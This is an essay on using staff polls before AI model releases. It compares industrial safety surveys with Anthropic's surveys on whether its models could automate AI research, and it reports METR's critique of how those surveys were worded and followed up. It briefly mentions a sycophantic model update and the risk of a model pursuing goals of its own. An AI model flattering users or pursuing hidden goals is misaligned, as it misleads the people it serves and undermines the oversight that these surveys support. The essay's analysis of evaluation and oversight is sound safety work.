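In late 2004 the Telos Group, a consultancy, surveyed 1,080 employees and interviewed 112, including 69 supervisors. After a fatal accident that September, the plant's manager, Don Parus, had asked for the "brutal facts" about its management, leadership and safety behaviour. Workers said management's first priority was making money and its last was people, according to ISHN's *BP refinery audit uncovers widespread cracks in safety culture*. Telos identified pressure for production, lack of time and understaffing as the main causes of accidents.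 Employees described dangerous conditions that continued after they reported them, because the plant would not shut the unit down. The consultants said they had never seen such intense worry about a catastrophe among the people closest to the equipment.

Telos's report was ready on January 21, 2005. The plant's leaders accepted it, and Parus wrote that the evidence was strong and that he took responsibility. In February the refinery's managers presented the main findings to two senior BP refining executives. BP had proposed cutting the plant's 2005 capital budget by 25%. Parus had argued that this was too deep and had won back less than half of the cut. The managers now asked for another $41 million for 2006.

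On March 15 the refinery's own safety plan warned that someone would probably be killed at the site within 12 to 18 months. Two days later Parus summarised the survey for supervisors and, in the same message, celebrated record profits and what might be the best safety figures ever. The explosion happened six days later.

The employees spoke up, the consultants reported their views accurately, and executives above the plant heard the findings. Supporters of release polls should worry about this case most. BP's refining leaders had considered stepping in further but decided against it because the injury rate had improved. That rate mostly reflected ordinary accidents such as falls, and the U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded that relying on it had hidden the growing danger of an explosion. OpenAI similarly gave good test scores more weight than warnings when it released its sycophantic update.

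The same safety plan recorded that people at the plant were not reporting all incidents because they feared the consequences, yet in the survey they told Telos a great deal about production pressure and failing equipment. The 112 who sat down with an interviewer were not strictly anonymous, but for many of them it seems to have been enough that an outsider was asking the questions on the manager's behalf.

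The survey was less useful for finding the particular hazard. The explosion followed a start-up in which operators overfilled a distillation tower. During the previous five years, the liquid in that tower had risen above the range of its level gauge in more than three-quarters of start-ups, but operators were used to this and had not reported it. The survey's broader complaints about training, staffing and equipment described causes of the accident, but managers could not have worked out from them which unit would explode.

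### A mixed result from the Deepwater Horizon

Survey results are harder to act on when they are partly good. On April 20, 2010, a blowout on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people and started a huge oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. Transocean, which owned the rig and leased it to BP, had hired the consultancy Lloyd's Register to examine its safety culture. Two inspectors visited from March 12 to 16 and interviewed at least 40 Transocean workers, individually and in focus groups, according to a summary by the law firm Parker Waichman.

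Workers on the rig said they often saw unsafe behaviour and feared reprisals for reporting mistakes. Some thought equipment was unreliable because drilling took priority over maintenance, according to the New York Times story excerpted by the Society of Environmental Journalists in *Workers on Doomed Rig Voiced Concern About Safety*. But the survey report, quoted in Government Executive's *Fear Kills* (2010), also found that almost everyone felt able to raise a safety concern and expected action on it, provided the people on the rig could fix the problem themselves.

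The national commission that investigated the spill reported in 2011 that 46% of the crew members surveyed thought some colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations, and 15% thought there were not always enough people to work safely. But Lloyd's Register judged the rig relatively strong in many of the main aspects of safety management. A Transocean executive who read this in early April would have had reason to hold meetings about reprisals, but no obvious reason to stop drilling. In any case, the blowout came only five weeks after the visit.

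A separate equipment inspection, which Urbina (2010) reported in the same story, was more specific. It found that key parts of the blowout preventer, the device meant to seal the well in an emergency, had not had a full inspection since 2000, although guidelines required one every three to five years. An executive could order that inspection the same day, whereas a finding that 46% of people sense fear is much harder to act on.

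Even a poll about the well itself, taken at the right time, might have failed. On the day of the blowout, a pressure test showed that the cement had not sealed the well, but the crew and BP's representatives persuaded themselves that the readings had an innocent explanation. If someone had polled them that afternoon, most would probably have said it was safe to continue. Lloyd's Register had noticed the general problem a month earlier, and wrote that Transocean's crews "don't always know what they don't know". AI researchers who had misread an evaluation would likewise give sincere but wrong answers to a poll.

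### Boeing asked about pressure

Boeing asked its staff a narrower question. Under American rules, some Boeing employees check aircraft on behalf of the government regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). They have to be able to refuse approval to their employer, a position close to that of a safety researcher at an AI company.

Boeing surveyed these employees in November 2016, while it was seeking certification for the 737 MAX. Two MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The House Transportation Committee got the survey results from a whistleblower. Its *Final Committee Report* on the MAX says, in the chapter on production pressure, that 39% of respondents had perceived undue pressure and 29% were worried about what would happen if they reported it.

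Respondents were well placed to know whether managers were pressuring them. But the survey wasn't about whether the MAX was safe, and someone could have felt heavy pressure over a cabin fitting and none over the flight-control software involved in both crashes. The 39% is also hard to judge without figures from earlier years or other manufacturers. The 29% is easier to interpret, since a regulator that depends on these employees to report problems should want it to be close to zero.

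The survey results seem to have led to little action before the crashes. In June 2019 and March 2020, the FAA sent Boeing letters of investigation about possible undue pressure (Claims Journal, 2020), the first more than two and a half years after the survey. According to Business Jet Traveler, the House committee found that in 2016 an employee working on the FAA's behalf raised concerns inside Boeing but did not pass them on to the regulator, and that the concerns did not lead to adequate design changes.

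### Warnings that nothing followed

Texas City, the Deepwater Horizon and the 737 MAX are famous because people died, which is also why journalists and investigators looked for old surveys. Cases chosen this way cannot show how often such surveys raise false alarms. If staff at half the world's refineries would have answered as staff at Texas City did, those answers gave no warning of the disaster there.

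Some of the missing cases are on record. British inspectors visited four of Transocean's North Sea rigs in 2009 and found many strengths alongside a culture of "discipline, blame and zero tolerance", according to SHP's *Blame culture prominent on Transocean rigs*. None of the four had a disaster like that of the Deepwater Horizon, another Transocean rig. The finding became national news only because a trade union obtained the report after the Deepwater Horizon exploded.

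An invented example shows how much the famous cases can mislead. Suppose 1,000 plants survey their workers and 200 get alarming results. In the next year, 10 plants have a major accident, and 8 of those are among the 200. Someone who studies only the accidents will find that 80% of them followed an alarming survey, but a manager who has just received an alarming survey faces a 4% chance of a major accident. That is sixteen times the risk at the other 800 plants and a good reason to spend money on repairs, yet 192 of the 200 plants with alarming results had no major accident that year.

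It would be unfair to count all 192 as mistakes, because the absence of an accident doesn't show that a warning was false. Some of those plants would have been dangerous but lucky, and others would have avoided an accident because the manager read the survey and fixed the valves.

### Whether safety surveys predict accidents

The better test is to survey many workplaces and compare the answers with what later happens at each one. Organisational psychologists have done this for decades with questionnaires on "safety climate", meaning how seriously employees think their workplace takes safety. A typical question is whether managers will stop a job that has become dangerous.

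*Workplace Safety*, a 2009 meta-analysis by Michael Christian and three colleagues, combined the available studies and reported the results as correlations. These run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship, and a negative one here means that better scores go with fewer accidents. The correlation between a worker's own perception of safety and accidents was weak, about −0.14. When researchers averaged the perceptions of people who worked together, it was about −0.39, the strongest link with accidents of any factor the meta-analysis covered.

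This supports asking a whole group, since averaging reduces the effect of one person's bad mood or unusual optimism. However, correlations between group averages tend to be larger than those between individuals for purely statistical reasons, so the contrast exaggerates how much better groups are at judging danger.

Many of the studies also compared workers' survey answers with accidents those workers had already had. An accident can make people rate their workplace as unsafe, and the resulting correlation doesn't show that low ratings predict accidents. Parus ordered the Texas City survey, for example, because someone had just died there.

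*Safety Climate and Injuries*, a 2010 paper by Jeremy Beus and three colleagues, examined separately how well safety climate predicts injuries and how well injuries predict safety climate. The correlation between an organisation's safety climate and its injuries was about −0.24 when the survey came first and about −0.29 when the injuries came first. Surveys therefore predict injuries, but injuries predict survey answers slightly better. The surveys' predictive link weakened as researchers counted injuries over longer periods, and badly designed questionnaires inflated it by including items that were not really about climate. Workers' view of management's commitment to safety was the most dependable predictor among the specific topics.

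A correlation of −0.24 is useful to an insurer with a thousand clients but nearly useless for deciding about one of them. If the workplaces were split in half at random, about 50% of each half would go on to have more injuries than the typical workplace. If they were split by score instead, on standard statistical assumptions, about 58% of the worse half would do so, compared with 42% of the better half.

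Most of this research counts common injuries, because catastrophes are too rare to correlate with survey results. A survey could therefore be good at predicting falls and cuts but miss the risk of an explosion. At BP's Texas City refinery, injury figures were improving while the danger of an explosion grew.

Nuclear power is a closer match. In a 2014 study, Stephanie Morrow, Kenneth Koves and Valerie Barnes, who worked for the US nuclear regulator and the industry's own safety institute, used a safety-culture questionnaire that nearly 2,900 employees at 63 American nuclear sites had answered in 2010. They compared each site's scores with records such as unplanned reactor shutdowns and the regulator's inspection findings. Sites with better scores tended to perform better on several of these measures in the same year, but the relationships were modest, and the evidence about the following year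 was weaker. With only 63 sites, a correlation has to reach about 0.25 to pass the usual test of statistical significance, so the study could easily have missed a weak but real predictive relationship.

None of the sites had a meltdown, so the researchers had to use smaller failures as a substitute. This is reasonable if small and large failures share causes. At nuclear plants they often do, because poor maintenance can lead to both unplanned shutdowns and serious accidents.

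### What carries over to a model release

All these questionnaires measured ongoing conditions, such as understaffing, which a refinery worker may see every day for months. A researcher who says a model should not be released is judging a single product, and often predicting what strangers will do with it. The correlations above are evidence only for answers about ongoing conditions. Nobody has run the equivalent study for polls on single decisions, which would need hundreds of launches, a poll before each one and a record of what went wrong.

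An AI company could borrow the better-tested part by adding a few questions about conditions to each release poll, such as whether employees had time to finish their tests and whether managers would delay the release if someone found a serious problem. Employees can answer these from experience, and the second is close to the item on management commitment that did best in the injury research. If the company kept the wording the same, it would soon know whether a result like 39% was normal or unusual for its staff, which outsiders still cannot tell about Boeing.

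Checking the answers against outcomes will take longer. A laboratory that releases six major models a year would need more than ten years to match the nuclear study's 63 data points, and its models, staff and tests would all have changed by then. It could learn faster by recording smaller failures, as the nuclear researchers did, such as how often it has to withdraw an update or how often outsiders defeat a safeguard in the first month. But it is much less clear for AI than for a reactor that smaller failures share causes with a catastrophe. The employee mistakes that lead to an irritating chatbot may have little to do with those that let a model help build a weapon.

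A release poll has one practical advantage over the survey at Texas City. Parus's superiors received a long list of complaints about a plant that was already running. Acting on it meant years of spending, and there was no particular day on which they had to choose. The people deciding whether to release a model do have such a day, and they can usually delay the release without losing much. NASA could act on the doubts about Starliner partly because another capsule was available to bring the crew home.

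An average is less trustworthy in a release poll than in a safety survey. Most workers at a plant can see whether it is short of staff, so two people in a hundred who disagree are probably mistaken. With a new model, those two may be the only people who ran the relevant test. At Thiokol, the engineers who argued hardest were the ones who had studied the seals, and Boisjoly had inspected the blackened grease that earlier flights left between the rings.

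## Writing questions that staff can answer

Anthropic has surveyed its researchers about new models several times, and the details it has published show how a badly worded question can spoil the answers. The surveys ask whether a model could do the whole job of an entry-level researcher, because AI that can do AI research might speed up its own development until the company can no longer assess the risks. In May 2025 the company asked four researchers about Claude Opus 4, and that November it asked 18 heavy users about Claude Opus 4.5. Nobody in either group thought the model could do the job.

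### Sixteen answers about Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026 the answers were less uniform. Claude Opus 4.6 did so well on most of Anthropic's automated research tests that the tests could no longer show it fell short of a researcher. According to the Opus 4.6 *System Card* (2026), Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. It asked them whether the model would probably become a drop-in replacement for a researcher at L4, its entry-level grade, after three months of better tools and "scaffolding", the software that lets a model plan, run programs and check its work.

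Eleven people said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do it. Several of the last five had given other answers that were hard to reconcile with a yes, such as that the model couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help, or that it barely sped up their own work. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It gave the final result as 0 out of 16.

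If Anthropic had answered yes, Opus 4.6 would have crossed a threshold in the company's safety policy. Anthropic would then have had to write a case explaining how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. It decided to write one anyway because it thought the model was in a "gray zone", so less depended on the survey than its unanimous result suggests. None of the 16 respondents believed the model could do the job with current or near-future tools, but Anthropic added in the card that some thought it could with sufficiently powerful ones.

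### METR's review of the survey

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models, examined how Anthropic used the survey in its February 2026 Risk Report. For METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic privately shared the survey questions and summaries of its conversations with the five employees.

These showed that one of the five had never directly said the model fell short. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR replied that Anthropic therefore could not report that none of the participants thought Opus 4.6 met the threshold. It suggested saying, more accurately, that one participant had not answered directly and the other fifteen had put the chance below 50% after follow-up. METR expected Anthropic to correct the public report. In May, METR (2026) published its original review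 alongside a version that assumed the corrections had been made, and recommended that people read the original.

METR was more concerned about the answer options. The lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so a researcher who saw a 0.1% chance had to choose the same answer as a colleague who saw a 45% chance. All sixteen respondents could have sincerely chosen it while thinking the model had nearly even odds of replacing a researcher by May.

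The survey's framing also suggested an answer. It was titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", where ASL-4 was the stricter safety level under consideration. Staff read in the opening lines that the survey was one of the main inputs on ruling that level in or out, and the crucial question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR did not object to telling staff the survey's purpose, but it thought the framing could plausibly have led them to understate the model's capabilities.

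The follow-up was also lopsided, because Anthropic contacted only the people whose answers were worrying. Employees may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. METR had seen only summaries, but it had no reason to think the pressure was strong here, and it classed both the follow-up and the framing as minor issues. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, was harsher. In comments that Mowshowitz reproduced in *Claude Opus 4.6*, he pointed to the initial figure of 11 out of 16 and saw clear potential for groupthink and social pressure.

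The survey had asked about "modest" improvements to the scaffolding, but Anthropic left out "modest" when it reported the result. The omission also mattered, because someone can doubt that a modest effort would be enough and still expect a large one to succeed.

METR also thought Anthropic had asked about the wrong event, the full replacement of a researcher. AI progress could accelerate dramatically if a model did all the programming, ran every experiment and analysed the results while people still chose the direction of research. The sixteen answers would not have revealed that danger, even if they were well calibrated.

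METR recommended a larger sample, neutral wording, and a better description of how long respondents had used the model and what access they had. It wanted Anthropic to add an option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)" or let people enter any percentage. It also suggested tracking other signs, such as how efficiently Anthropic's training methods use computing power.

METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. METR based its agreement on its own testing and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a field of research. Anthropic's executives had neither when they released the model in February. The survey's flawed questions matter even though the conclusion was right, because a pre-release survey has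 to be reliable before such evidence exists.

### What Anthropic did next

Anthropic repeated the survey in April for Claude Mythos Preview, a much more capable model that it gave only to selected partners. The model's *System Card* (2026) reports that one of 18 participants thought it was already a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher or engineer. Four more thought it had a 50% chance of becoming one with three months of work on the scaffolding. This time Anthropic left the answers as they were, which was an improvement. But it added that it suspected the numbers would fall after a "clarifying dialogue", as they had for Opus 4.6, and so used February's one-sided follow-up as a reason to discount April's answers. Anthropic may have been right, but it could have checked by sending all 18 participants the same short message.

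The two surveys can't show whether staff had become more worried. Five of 16 people gave worrying first answers in February, and five of 18 did in April. But the February question asked whether the chance was above 50%, and four of the April respondents put it at exactly 50%.

By April the survey also no longer matched the policy, because Anthropic had replaced its old threshold with two new ones. A model would now cross a threshold if it could substitute for all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it dramatically accelerated AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. A question about one entry-level job does not directly test either. Anthropic took the results as consistent with the model being below both thresholds, but based its decision mainly on the judgement of its Responsible Scaling Officer, who had talked to employees and watched how research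 was going.

In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 no longer used the survey as evidence for its conclusion about AI research. It relied most on daily use, along with an index of benchmark scores and internal measures of how much AI speeds up the company's work. Anthropic wrote that its staff had used the model extensively and that the model did not seem close to replacing them. In September, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 similarly described the model as "far from substituting" for researchers and reported no sustained doubling in the pace of development.

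These measures have advantages over the survey. A leading title can't bias a benchmark index, and a company learns more from months of daily use by all its staff than from 16 survey forms. But "we have used it and it does not seem close" is still staff opinion, without the number of people who agreed. If a fifth of Anthropic's researchers thought Opus 5 was close, readers could not tell from that sentence. Anthropic could have fixed the survey by following METR's suggestions and asking about the new thresholds.

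In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR's broader investigation of Anthropic used employee surveys, about 15 interviews and performance data, and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace. Days later, Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed that threshold. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) accepted the company's conclusions on biology and, tentatively, on misalignment, but disputed this one and described such borderline assessments as "a function of vibes". Asking staff a fixed set of questions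 would at least show how many of them share the same impression.

### Define the event and the date

Anthropic says that some of the five people it contacted about Opus 4.6 had been forecasting a different threshold from the one it meant. The question was at fault because it left respondents to decide how much supervision a "drop-in replacement" may have, whether it must do every part of the job, and how good its work must be. A researcher who mostly writes short programs could say yes and one who spends months planning experiments could say no, even if they agreed about what the model can do.

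Questions about productivity have the same problem. In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 employees how much Mythos Preview increased their output, and the median answer was fourfold, according to The Decoder. A month later the company concluded that the model was not doubling the pace of AI progress. Anthropic explained in the Mythos Preview card that even doubling everyone's productivity would speed up progress by much less than a factor of two, partly because extra research effort brings diminishing returns. It also thought the fourfold estimate was somewhat high.

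In a survey of 349 technical workers that METR (2026) published in May, respondents said AI had made them about three times as fast but had raised the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2, depending on the question. *METR's latest AI survey says developers feel faster, but value is murkier* (2026) suggests that the answers differ because speed is easier to feel than value. An executive who had asked the same people only about speed would have gotten a much higher number.

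An event is well defined if two people who disagree about it today could settle the disagreement later without arguing over words. For the entry-level researcher, the survey could have asked: "Suppose we give the model 20 week-long tasks that we would otherwise give to new L4 researchers, with at most two hours of human help on each. What is the probability that by June 1 it completes at least 15 to a standard that the team's manager accepts?" Anthropic could then run the test. The question should also name the model version and the tools it may use, since an experimental scaffold more than doubled Opus 4.6's performance in one of Anthropic's tests.

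If a question covers only the 20 tasks, a researcher who is worried about something else can't say so in their answer. The questionnaire therefore needs an open question at the end about which serious risk it has missed.

### Let people give small numbers

An answer of "less than 50%" could mean 40%, 1% or 0.01%, and for a catastrophe the differences between these matter far more than which side of 50% the answer falls on. Suppose a company makes ten major releases, each with the same independent chance of a severe incident. At 40% per release, at least one severe incident is almost certain. At 1% the chance is nearly 10%, and at 0.01% it is about 0.1%.

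Adding METR's "<1%" option would clearly help, but letting people type a number is better, because the listed options affect people's answers. In a German experiment published in 1985, Norbert Schwarz and colleagues asked people how much television they watched each day. When the options ran from half an hour to more than two and a half hours, 16% reported more than two and a half hours. When the lowest option was "up to two and a half hours", 38% did. People seem to treat the middle of a scale as normal, so a researcher who sees boxes for 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% may conclude that 2% is an unusual answer.

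Very small chances are easier to write as "1 in 5,000" than as 0.02%, so the form should accept both. It should also have a box for "I can't estimate this". Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin argued in a 1999 paper, *Fifty–Fifty=50%?*, that people often write "50%" when they mean that they have no idea. Some of the four people who put Mythos Preview at exactly 50% may have meant that, and nobody can now tell which ones did.

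Asking staff to type a probability does not make them good forecasters. METR doubts that staff can accurately judge how AI affects their own work, because in a trial it ran, experienced developers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. A researcher who types 0.02% may have no basis for choosing it over 0.2%. But if answers range from 0.001% to 5%, the company can see the disagreement and ask why it is so wide, whereas it would have been hidden if everyone had ticked "unlikely".

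Cut-offs cause the same trouble when a company reports a result. Anthropic said publicly in August 2026 that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR, working from the private version of the same report, calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public statement was accurate by that indicator, but readers couldn't tell from it how close the speed-up was to the cut-off.

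### Ask about the harm and the release separately

Two researchers who both see a 1% chance that a model will contribute to a major cyberattack may disagree about releasing it, because one expects defenders to use it to repair thousands of programs first and the other thinks no product is worth the risk. If the company asks only "Is this model safe enough to release?", it will record a yes and a no, as if they disagreed about how dangerous the model is. Two others may both answer yes even though one puts the chance of harm at 0.01% and the other at 5%, and their answers won't show that difference.

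The Opus 4.6 survey partly mixed the two kinds of question. Before asking staff what the model could do, it reminded them that their answers would help decide whether stricter safety rules applied. Staff therefore had a reason to lower their estimates if they thought the rules were excessive, or raise them if they wanted the rules. Staff at a small company will usually know what a survey is for, so hiding its purpose is pointless. It is better to let them vote separately on the decision, so that they don't have to use the forecast to express a preference.

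The vote should offer the choices executives really have. A researcher who opposes a general release in March may be happy with a release to vetted partners or a four-week delay. If the form offers only yes and no, their "no" would look the same as a "no" from a colleague who thinks the company should never release the model.

### Ask what would change the answer

The written comments in Anthropic's surveys were arguably more useful than the count because they suggest tests that Anthropic could run. Staff said that Opus 4.6 lacked "taste", struggled to revise its plans when it learned something new and lost track of large codebases. Commenting on Mythos Preview, they again mentioned taste and week-long, ambiguous tasks.

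A release poll can ask for such tests directly: "What result would most change your estimate, and what would your new estimate be?" The question requires staff to state a vague worry in a form that others can check. An answer that no result would change the estimate is also useful, since it may mean that the objection is one of principle or that nobody knows how to measure the danger.

To answer this question, someone who puts the chance of harm at 0.01% must say what evidence would raise that estimate. If they name a test that the company hasn't run, their confidence depends on an assumption about the result. Executives can then decide whether to take a week to run it.

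### Settle the wording and the follow-up first

Anthropic did not decide in advance how many yes answers would count against Opus 4.6. It broadly expected a model over the threshold to get "many affirmative responses" across most or all parts of the company. Five out of 16 could be few or many by that standard, and anyone deciding which would already have known the result.

The company's decision to contact respondents is easier to defend than critics suggest. If 10 of 100 researchers hold an alarming view and one in ten of each group misreads the question, nine of the 90 unworried researchers will give an alarming answer by mistake, and one of the 10 worried researchers will give a reassuring one. The poll will then record 18 alarming answers, almost double the true number. If the company contacts only those 18 people and the conversations correct only misreadings, the count falls to nine,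 close to the true 10.

Conversations can correct misreadings, but they can also pressure people into softening honest answers. If three of the nine worried people do this because a colleague has asked them to justify their answers, the count drops to six. The conversations can't raise the count, because nobody has contacted the other 82 people, including the one who is worried but ticked the wrong box. The company can't tell from the final number which conversations clarified an answer and which pressured someone into changing one.

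The organiser can prevent most misunderstandings by giving the draft questions to three or four researchers who won't take part in the poll and asking them to explain each question in their own words. If one of them thinks "replacement" allows a human to check the work every hour and another doesn't, the wording needs to change.

Some respondents will still contradict themselves. The form can catch this by showing everyone the same message before they submit, whether they say the model can replace a researcher but can't manage a week-long task, or say replacement is unlikely but report that the model finishes week-long tasks in a day. Respondents can then correct or explain their answers without a manager knowing. If the organiser still needs to clarify something after the poll closes, they should send every respondent the same written note, and the company should report the first and revised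 answers together.

The plan should also include the sentence that will announce the result. Before the survey on Opus 4.6, Anthropic could have written: "__ of 16 respondents first said that replacement was likely or already possible, and __ said so after we contacted them. __ did not give a clear answer." After filling in those blanks, Anthropic would have found it hard to write "none of the participants".

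### One bad question and four better ones

Suppose a company plans to release a model called H to all its paying customers on March 1, 2027. Some researchers fear that H could help criminals break into computer systems. A manager drafts a poll with the title "H launch readiness: ruling out severe cyber risk" and one question:

> Given our strong safeguards, is H likely to cause serious harm that would justify delaying the launch? Likely (>50%) / Unlikely (<50%)

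The title gives away the hoped-for result and the question praises the safeguards it ought to be testing. "Serious harm" could mean a stolen password or a national power cut, at any time in the future. The question also joins a forecast to a decision, so a researcher who sees a 5% chance of disaster and wants to delay has no accurate answer to give. A neutral title, such as "Staff estimates for model H", and four questions would do better:

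1. Suppose we release the February 15 version of H to all paying customers on March 1, 2027, with the safeguards in the attached report. What is the probability that, before March 1, 2028, attackers use H in a cyberattack that causes more than $1 billion in damage and that they probably could not have carried out without H? Give any percentage, or "1 in __", or tick "I can't estimate this".
2. Under the same conditions, what is the probability that by March 31, 2027, we confirm at least one case of someone getting past the safeguards and using H to write a working attack on a previously unknown flaw? Answer in the same way.
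3. What should we do on March 1: release H to all paying customers, release it only to vetted security firms, wait four weeks, or hold it back until further notice? What is your main reason?
4. What result could we obtain within four weeks that would most change your answer to question 1 or 3, and what would your new answer be? Please also name any serious risk that these questions miss.

Question 1 is about the harm that matters most. If such an attack happens, someone must judge whether the attackers needed H, so the company should name two or three outside investigators in advance. Question 2 covers a smaller and more likely failure, so the company can start checking its staff's forecasts in April.

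Two hypothetical researchers would both have ticked "Unlikely" on the manager's draft. The first answers 1 in 2,000 to question 1 and 15% to question 2, and would release H to everyone. The second answers 3% and 60%, and would wait four weeks because nobody has tested the safeguards against attackers who split one job across many accounts. If two weeks of such tests found no way through, the second researcher would lower the 3% to 0.5% and support the release. The manager's poll would have recorded no objection from either researcher, but from the longer poll the company would learn that their risk estimates differ sixtyfold and which test it could start the next morning.

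## Choosing whom to ask and how far to trust them

The company could poll everyone it employs about model H, all its technical staff, a random sample of them, or only people who have tested H. These polls would differ enormously in size. Anthropic had around 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026 (Cameron, 2026, *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*), but only 18 people took part in its April survey on Mythos Preview.

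### Who should receive the questions

If the company asks everyone, nobody can accuse it of picking friendly respondents, and it will hear from people outside the research managers' control. But most lawyers and salespeople have no basis for estimating whether H can write a working attack. Thousands of people would also learn that a launch is near and may be in doubt. At a publicly traded company, that could be market-sensitive information, and staff who traded on it could be breaking the law.

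Even if only technical staff are asked, some will be guessing, because an engineer who keeps the data centres running may know no more about H's hacking ability than a lawyer does. Polling a random sample of technical staff is easier to keep quiet than polling them all, and still gives a fair estimate of what they think as a group. But often only a few people know much about a particular danger, and a sample can miss them. If four of 1,000 technical staff ran the hacking tests, a random sample of 100 would miss all four about two times in three.

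The people who tested H know the most about it, but they are the least independent. They have often worked together for weeks with the same tools, so they may share mistakes, as the Deepwater Horizon crew did when they explained away a bad pressure test result. Someone who designed a test also has a reason to believe it was good enough.

Whoever draws up the list of testers can also influence the result. For *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, Anthropic (2025) recruited 132 engineers and researchers through internal channels and by directly approaching people in a range of teams. That was a reasonable way to learn how staff use Claude, but in a release poll the same method would let an organiser skip known critics, and enthusiasts would volunteer first.

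A written rule avoids this. The company could ask everyone who ran a safety test on H or used it for at least ten hours, plus a random sample of other technical staff, and report the two groups separately. The company should settle the rule before anyone sees which names it selects.

All respondents also need the same test results, description of the safeguards, and list of what the company did not test. Otherwise two estimates may differ only because one person has read the hacking report and the other hasn't. But an error in the shared material will mislead everyone, so someone outside the launch team should assemble it and include links to the raw results for anyone who wants to check them.

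The form should ask how many hours each person has spent with H and on what kind of work. METR wanted this information about the respondents to the Opus 4.6 survey. An afternoon of conversation may be enough to notice that a model flatters people, but not to judge whether it can carry out a week-long attack. A company that sets a minimum of ten hours has to give people that time, which would have been difficult in the single week OpenAI allowed for testing GPT-4o.

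### Experience did not stop developers misjudging AI

Polling insiders makes sense only if they judge well, and METR's best-known experiment gives reason for caution. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) studied 16 developers doing 246 tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI tools. Beforehand, the developers expected the tools to cut their time by 24%. The tools made tasks take 19% longer, but afterward the developers still thought they had saved 20%.

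These developers knew their work well, had just used the tools, and still got the direction of the effect wrong. The measurement was imprecise, with a plausible range of 2% to 39% longer, but even the low end contradicts what they believed.

The slowdown finding is out of date. In a larger trial that began in August 2025, METR (2026) found that AI cut task time by 18% for ten developers from the original study and by 4% for 47 new ones, though both confidence intervals included zero. METR thinks the true gains were probably larger, because some developers refused to join a study that would make them do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who joined said they had held back tasks for the same reason. METR no longer has a reliable figure for the speed-up but still warns that developers' own estimates can be quite unreliable.

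The developers still seem to have had some idea of where AI would help, even if they misjudged how much. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the later data and found a 12% speed-up on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6% across the sample. This is one exploratory analysis of troubled data, but it suggests asking staff to compare H with the company's previous model as well as to estimate an absolute risk.

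### Insiders' record on AI progress

Insiders look better when the subject is how fast AI will improve. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and "superforecasters", who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd estimates that what they predicted for the next six months generally took six to 18 months.

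Some forecasts were far off. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. Todd says AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. In 2025 Todd, who was more bullish than most forecasters on the same panel, predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026. By September it had reached 94%.

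This is a reason to listen to insiders about what H will be able to do, but a weaker one than it seems. Company leaders have a commercial motive to predict rapid progress, and they would have scored well in this period even if they had followed only that motive. Many of the forecasts also depended on whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would continue, so getting a dozen of them right is closer to making one good guess than twelve. The forecasts were about progress rather than harm, and a researcher who is right about H's hacking ability may still be wrong about whether criminals will use it.

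### Testing respondents with seed questions

A company can check its own respondents by including seed questions, whose answers the organiser already knows or will soon learn. The best-developed way to use them is the Classical Model, which the risk analyst Roger Cooke devised to decide how much weight to give each expert's forecasts.

One seed question for H might be "Outside testers made 300 attempts last week to get past H's safeguards. How many succeeded?" Each respondent gives a low, a middle and a high figure. They should think the true number has a 5% chance of being below the low figure, a 50% chance of being below the middle one and a 95% chance of being below the high one.

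The organiser then gives each person two scores. The calibration score measures how well the true answers fit the stated chances. It is the probability that a perfectly calibrated person would do at least this badly through bad luck. The information score is higher when someone's ranges are narrow. Multiplying the scores gives the person's weight:

weight = calibration × information, or zero if calibration falls below a cut-off

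The organiser sets the cut-off at whatever level gives the combined forecast the best score on the seed questions.

With 20 seed questions, a perfectly calibrated person should expect one true answer below their low figures, nine between their low and middle figures, nine between their middle and high figures, and one above their high figures. Someone who gets exactly this pattern has a calibration score of 1. An overconfident colleague might instead have counts of four, six, six and four, which give a calibration score of about 0.006. The colleague would get about 1% of the first person's weight, even if their narrower ranges earned double the information score.

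### Whether the weights beat a simple average

Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 44 of 45 early studies. But, as *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out, the comparison used the same seed questions that were used to set the weights. A fair test sets the weights with some of the seed questions and checks the forecasts on the others.

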